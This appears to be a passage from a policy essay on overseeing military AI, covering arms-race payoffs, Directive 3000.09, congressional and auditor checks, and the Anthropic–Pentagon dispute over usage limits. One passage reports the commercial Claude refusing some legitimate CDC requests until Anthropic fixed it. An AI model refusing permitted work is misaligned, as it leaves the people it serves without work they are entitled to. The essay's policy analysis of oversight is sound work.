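A gains 2 from oversight whatever B does, so this is not a dilemma and A has no reason to wait for an agreement. But this kind of oversight slows the race only to 8, and the joint best is 2. Overseers who answer only to A's citizens have no reason to care about B's lost standing or its accidents. If officials also had to count accident harm to the rival, both states would slow only to 6, and getting from there to 2 would still take a bargain.

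When A alone introduces oversight, A gains 2 and B gains 12. A's payoff already includes its lost standing, so A is better off on balance. But a leader willing to lose 1 to make the rival lose 5 will still refuse oversight, because refusing makes B lose six times as much as A. This may explain some of the resistance from officials who talk about AI mainly in terms of winning.

Overseers can also slow a state too much. An official who expects the blame for an accident to be twice the harm it does to the country will choose a speed of 6, which leaves A just as badly off as a speed of 10. The Pentagon has made both mistakes. It cut short the tests of the V-22, and it kept pairing Apaches with Shadows for years after units found that the pairing didn't work.

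### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and have a clear way to switch the system off. The stated aim of the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is to make failures less likely and less harmful.

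The directive's senior reviews give named people a reason to ask about test results, because they will share the blame if the weapon fails. In the worked example, the review would make the person who chooses the speed bear some of the harm from an accident.

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of the approvals a weapon needs. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the revision imposed no major new limits and helped weapon builders by making the process clearer. So a rule can make adoption both easier and more orderly.

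The directive has two large gaps. The Pentagon wrote it and can waive or rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It also applies only to weapons, and Maven, which recommended the school in Minab as a target, is software that advises the people who use weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, would treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which could bring such software under the directive.

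President Trump ordered an update to the rule in a June memorandum, but the update has not been made public, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. According to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the update was meant partly to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also requires a yearly review, which officials could use to tighten the rule as they learn how systems fail, but could equally use to loosen it a little each year.

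A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect American and allied forces if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' use of their own judgement. A senator's letter cannot force an answer, but from January 2027 Gallego's party will control the committees that can hold hearings and issue subpoenas.

### Congress, testers and auditors

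Congress has stronger tools for oversight than letters. According to National Law Review, if President Trump sets up the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, he must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate must confirm the four-star officer who leads it. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. That command would both buy and test drones, which is a reason for someone outside it to check the results.

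Some of the scrutiny comes from the president's own party. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that Roger Wicker and Mike Rogers, the Republicans who lead the two armed services committees, have warned against such large changes without a clear strategy. The budget has been the most effective check so far, since Congress has granted almost none of the increase for DAWG. But most of that resistance came from disputes about the overall budget. Unlike a test, which ideally stops only bad systems, refusing money also holds back good ones.

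Testing offices find faults before soldiers do if they have enough staff. Hegseth could cut the Pentagon's testing office deeply because the law protects its existence more than its staffing. Auditors usually get involved later. GAO can demand documents, publish its findings and recommend changes, but it cannot order the Pentagon to make them. Inspectors general, who investigate their own departments, are easier to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

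New American measures on frontier AI mostly apply to developers rather than government users. Six of the companies that signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026 agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three proposals in Congress that would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. These measures would help agencies indirectly by giving them safer models to buy, but a commander could still use a safe model badly.

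Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays *New York Times* reporting, describes another gap in oversight. The administration has discussed reviewing new models for risks to classified systems and to the communications networks behind nuclear weapons, but open models, which anyone can download and modify, are exempt. In a June memorandum, Trump told the Pentagon to adapt open-source AI for military use, so the armed forces may end up relying on models that did not go through the review.

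### Two layers of secrecy

All of these checks need information, and Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes it harder to get. Her first black box is the secrecy around national security, where governments make some of their most important decisions with the least public scrutiny. The second is AI itself, because people often cannot work out why a model produced a particular answer. Patel (2025), reviewing the book, says its central question is how to hold the executive accountable under these conditions.

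A senator with a security clearance can see classified information about the armed forces' AI models and still not understand how the models work. Engineers outside government may know how such models fail but not which ones the armed forces use.

If overseers hear about only one faulty system in four, and recognise the fault in half of those, they catch one fault in eight. The penalty for each caught fault would then have to be eight times the harm to make an official take the full harm into account. Software faults rarely damage an official's career that much, and when a fault kills people, no damage to a career could be eight times the harm.

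Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the rules have any effect. After the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, a news site spent months asking the Pentagon how it was carrying out the new reviews, then published *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023). The Pentagon could publish the number of reviews and waivers each year without naming a weapon. American intelligence agencies already publish yearly statistics on some of their surveillance powers.

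Good records make it a little easier to examine what an AI system did. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 require software teams to record which models and versions they used to write or test their code, so if the code later fails, investigators will know which model wrote it. A person must also approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules describe AI as a way to deliver software faster, so the department can still add a check while trying to speed up.

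### Whether a supplier can act as a check

Contracts can also control how a government uses AI, because a buyer and a seller can agree to terms that no law requires. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, began using a new clause for large language models on 19 October 2026. It covers data protection, cyber incident reporting and system performance, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause, which the agency narrowed after companies objected to earlier drafts, mainly protects the government from its suppliers.

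Anthropic wanted terms that would restrict the government's use of Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

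According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the January memorandum then made this demand general policy and gave officials 180 days to write it into contracts.

In February, Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that fully autonomous weapons may prove vital one day, but that today's models are too unreliable to run them. On surveillance, he objects that the law already lets the government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law therefore offers little protection if the law predates this capability.

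Hegseth objected that a company was claiming a veto over military operations. The objection is serious because voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, and an army cannot have a supplier deciding mid-battle what its software may do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

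On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Claude was still running inside Maven when the war with Iran began the next day.

The ban has been hard to carry out. Hindustan Times reports that in mid-July the Air Force told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later, it told them they did not have to do so immediately, though the litigation could change that. The NSA kept its experimental access to Mythos, which it was also using to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

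Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who decided | Judge Rita Lin | Three appeal judges, by 2 to 1 |
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Anyone who may "manipulate" a product |
| Result | The designation was unlawful | The designation stands |

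Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that Michael had emailed the company a day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and that her ruling concerned the much broader punishment.

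The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic meant well. But the judges thought that under the broader law it mattered only "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority counted this as manipulating the product. Refusals had already caused minor trouble in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

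Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now treat any contractor as a risk because it enforced restrictions that officials disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the ruling might even cover a company whose software stops working when a customer doesn't pay.

The government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep its ban on Claude in defence work (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel decisions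 that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reposts these remarks. The restrictions he described are much wider than the two at issue in Lin's account of the negotiations.

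The two limits were a weak check on the race. Lin found that they existed only in writing. Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used its model. Amodei wrote that, as far as the company knew, the limits had not delayed the armed forces' adoption of Claude. The Pentagon could also turn to other companies. If the next-best model is three months behind, a supplier's refusal sets the Pentagon back roughly three months. Mythos had fewer substitutes, which is probably why the NSA kept it. So a supplier's influence depends on its market position, which has little to do with whether its limits are wise.

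The dispute may affect other suppliers more than it affects the Pentagon. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A company that sees a flaw in its product now has more reason to keep quiet about it. Even if Hegseth is right that suppliers should have no say over operations, their silence would weaken oversight, because they know the most about how their models fail.

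An "any lawful use" clause makes the law the only limit on use. Congress could write both of Anthropic's limits into a statute, which every supplier and official would then have to follow. Directive 3000.09 gives less protection, because the Pentagon can widen the permitted uses by relaxing its own rule.

American courts can act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case, and foreign victims of an air strike seldom have that right. Judges also defer to the armed forces in wartime. In April, Anthropic asked the appeals court to suspend the ban. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI technology during a war, and refused, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

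### Checks in China and Germany

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The national legislature approves a single headline figure for defence and has never rejected a budget. The commission issues the rules for testing military equipment, most recently in 2022. The 2023 civilian rules on generative AI cover services to the public and exempt organisations that use it internally.

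The remaining check is the party's own inspectors, who can be harsher than any American auditor. In 2023 the PLA began investigating corruption in equipment purchases, and in 2024 the party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had once run the purchasing department. Lim writes that after the latest purges, the commission's only remaining member besides Xi is Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

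These inspectors look for disloyalty and bribery, and they may have mixed effects on AI adoption. An officer who fears an investigation might avoid buying software from a questionable supplier, but might also hide a failed test. Lim finds articles in the military newspaper that raise concerns about fabricated data, which suggests the military is familiar with the problem.

German legislators have much more control over what their army buys. The defence ministry has long had to submit each contract above €25 million to the parliament's budget committee. Germany argued for about a decade over whether its drones should carry weapons, and in December 2020 the Social Democrats, then part of the government, blocked the plan to arm them. The committee approved missiles for the drones in April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Oversight had slowed Germany down for years,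 but only while the danger seemed remote.

In February 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against laws in two federal states, Hesse and Hamburg, that let police analyse large amounts of personal data automatically. Hesse, whose police were using software from Palantir, rewrote its law that year, and the police kept the software under tighter conditions. The EU's AI Act would not place such limits on the army, because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

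### Whether oversight amounts to disarmament

In September, the Pentagon's AI chief used the phrase "unilateral disarmament" about calls to slow the development of AI. A former American official quoted by Hindustan Times used it about cutting off Mythos completely. Neither was talking about oversight in general.

It fits Mythos fairly well, because falling behind in cyber defence does damage quickly. It is a poor fit for the testing of a targeting system, because a state that rejects a weapon that doesn't work has not disarmed. In the worked example, A is better off with oversight even if B has none, as long as oversight doesn't cut A's speed below 6.

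Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former national security officials also reject the charge in Anthropic's case. They told the appeals court that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).

Steckler goes further and argues that good oversight can speed up adoption, because soldiers avoid equipment they don't trust. He wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing and oversight, with more money for realistic test sites and for teams that attack systems to find their weaknesses, and with clear minimum standards for new systems.

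The V-22's history supports him. Cutting its tests saved time at first, but after two fatal crashes in 2000 the aircraft was grounded until May 2002. Other evidence counts against him. More than half of the Pentagon's staff tried GenAI.mil within ten months, and few of them can have waited for test results. Some staff at Central Command trusted Maven more than they had reason to. People will adopt software they trust, even if nobody has tested it properly.

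Steckler's claim is therefore most convincing for weapons that can kill their users, and weakest for software whose mistakes are hard to see. Steckler offers it as a judgement and does not measure adoption with and without testing. If the claim is right, good testing in the example would leave both countries safer but would do little to end the race. Suppose A's testers find enough faults to halve the harm from A's own systems. A's best speed rises from 8 to 9, and with B still at 10, A's payoff rises from −28 to −19.5. B's payoff rises too, from −18 to −15, because it suffers fewer of A's accidents.

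### Whether a rival would be reassured

Domestic limits might also affect the race by changing what a rival expects, at least in the trust game. In that game, each army tests its system if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Suppose China thinks there is a 40% chance that the American army will test a new system properly, and Congress then passes a law that requires the test. If a country that means to test would pass such a law 90% of the time, and one that means to rush only 30%, China should raise its estimate to 67%, which is enough to make testing its own best choice. But if the Pentagon can waive the law in secret, a country that means to rush is just as likely to pass it as one that means to test, so China's estimate should stay at 40%.

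By this standard, Directive 3000.09 offers little reassurance, because the Pentagon can waive the reviews and has said little about them. A statute with few exceptions and published figures on waivers would offer more. The Chinese newspaper's promises that commanders will always decide have a similar weakness, because American analysts cannot see whether officers keep them.

Nuclear testing offers an encouraging precedent, because a limit that a legislature imposed on its own government helped to prepare an international agreement. Russia announced a halt to its tests in 1991, and France did so in April 1992. That autumn Congress imposed a nine-month halt on American tests, although President Bush opposed it. President Clinton extended the halt, and in 1996 countries began signing a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. The treaty has never taken effect, partly because the US Senate refused to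 approve it in 1999.

Other countries could use seismographs to confirm that nuclear tests had stopped, but they had no similar instrument to confirm that the United States had given up biological weapons after Nixon renounced them. Military use of AI is closer to the biological weapons case. American hearings, court rulings and GAO reports give Chinese analysts some evidence of how the Pentagon behaves. China publishes nothing comparable, so American oversight could reassure Beijing more easily than Chinese oversight could reassure Washington.

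Domestic rules could also supply the definitions that an agreement needs. Just Security complains that people use "autonomous weapon", "semi-autonomous" and similar terms interchangeably, and sees the directive's update as a chance to define them more precisely. Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen did not define human involvement in a military operation. If American rules set a minimum time for a person to check a target and listed the information that person must see, negotiators would have a definition to debate, and Chinese officials could ask whether American commanders follow it.
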